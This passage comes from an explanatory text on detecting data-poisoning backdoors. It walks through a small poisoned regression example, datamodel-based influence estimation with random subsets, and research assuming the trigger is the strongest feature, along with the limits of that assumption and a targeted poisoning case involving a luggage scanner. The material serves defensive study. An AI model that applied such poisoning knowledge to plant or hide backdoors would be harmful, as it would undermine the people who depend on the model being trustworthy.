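The mean-shift Lasso also has one penalised unknown per training example, but it represents an error in that example's label. Here the unknown is the example's effect on the target, which can be large even if the example's residual is zero.

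In the earlier example with a tag, the model y = 2x − 6 · tag fits all seven rows exactly, including the two tagged poisoned ones and the five untagged clean ones, so the mean-shift Lasso flags nothing.

Suppose an analyst notices that a tagged input with x = 3 gets a prediction of 0 when it should be 6. The analyst refits the model on random subsets, including each row with probability one half, and leaves the tag's weight at zero when no tagged row is present. Apart from rare subsets with no clean rows, the prediction is 0 if the subset contains at least one of the two poisoned rows and 6 otherwise. Adding one poisoned row therefore lowers the prediction by 6 when the other is absent, which happens half the time, and has no effect when the other is present. The datamodel gives each poisoned row a weight of about −3 and each clean row a weight close to zero, which the l1 penalty can set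 to exactly zero.

Deleting one row at a time would have missed both poisoned rows, because either one is enough to keep the backdoor in place. Random subsets avoid this problem, but their size matters. With ten such poisoned rows and many clean ones, a subset of half the data that leaves out one poisoned row also leaves out the other nine in only 1 of 512 cases, and each poisoned row's weight shrinks to about −0.01. With subsets of a tenth of the data, each of these weights would be about −2.3.

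The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since every data point in this regression requires training a network. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) uses a similar design to estimate the average change in an output when an example joins a random subset. Its Lasso can work with fewer trained models than there are training examples if only a few examples matter for the output. Even so, retraining a large language model hundreds of times is hardly practical, so Thota and Nilizadeh estimate influence from a single trained model.

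### A backdoor or a natural feature

The analyst in the seven-row example started from a prediction known to be wrong. If the target had been an untagged input, the poison would not have changed the prediction, and the analyst could not have used the datamodel to find it. An analyst who hasn't yet seen a failure doesn't know which outputs to examine.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that such a search can't succeed in general. Without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature, as the tag was. Every backdoor detection method must therefore rely on some assumption, stated or not.

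Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding training examples that have it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. The defender doesn't know which feature the attacker used, a difficulty noted in lecture slides from Northeastern University. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of all features at once, with a datamodel for each training example, and treat the strongest as the backdoor.

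This works in the seven-row example. When one poisoned row is left out of training, adding the other changes the prediction for the left-out row by 6. No clean row has nearly as large an average effect on another, because the remaining clean rows can usually take its place. The two poisoned rows therefore stand out as a pair that strongly support each other.

Khaddaj and colleagues report that their method was effective against a wide range of backdoor attacks, and that models trained on the remaining data kept high accuracy. But the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature can fail. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature is a natural one, such as a rare drug that only a few patients take, and the method would flag those patients. If a dataset is poisoned but the trigger is weaker than some natural feature, the method could miss the attacker's examples and flag honest ones.

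A known failure gives the analyst information that isn't in the training data. If the analyst knows that the correct prediction for the tagged input is 6, they can conclude that the tag doesn't lower the response and suspect the rows that taught the model that it does. Clean examples can also contribute to a mistake, so some of the examples with large weights may not be poisoned, but the analyst then has a short list to check.

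But someone has to notice the failure first, and a targeted attack gives few chances to do so. Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one bag as safe. The scanner passes its tests and works normally on all other luggage, so the analyst may have no wrong output to trace until that bag has gone through.
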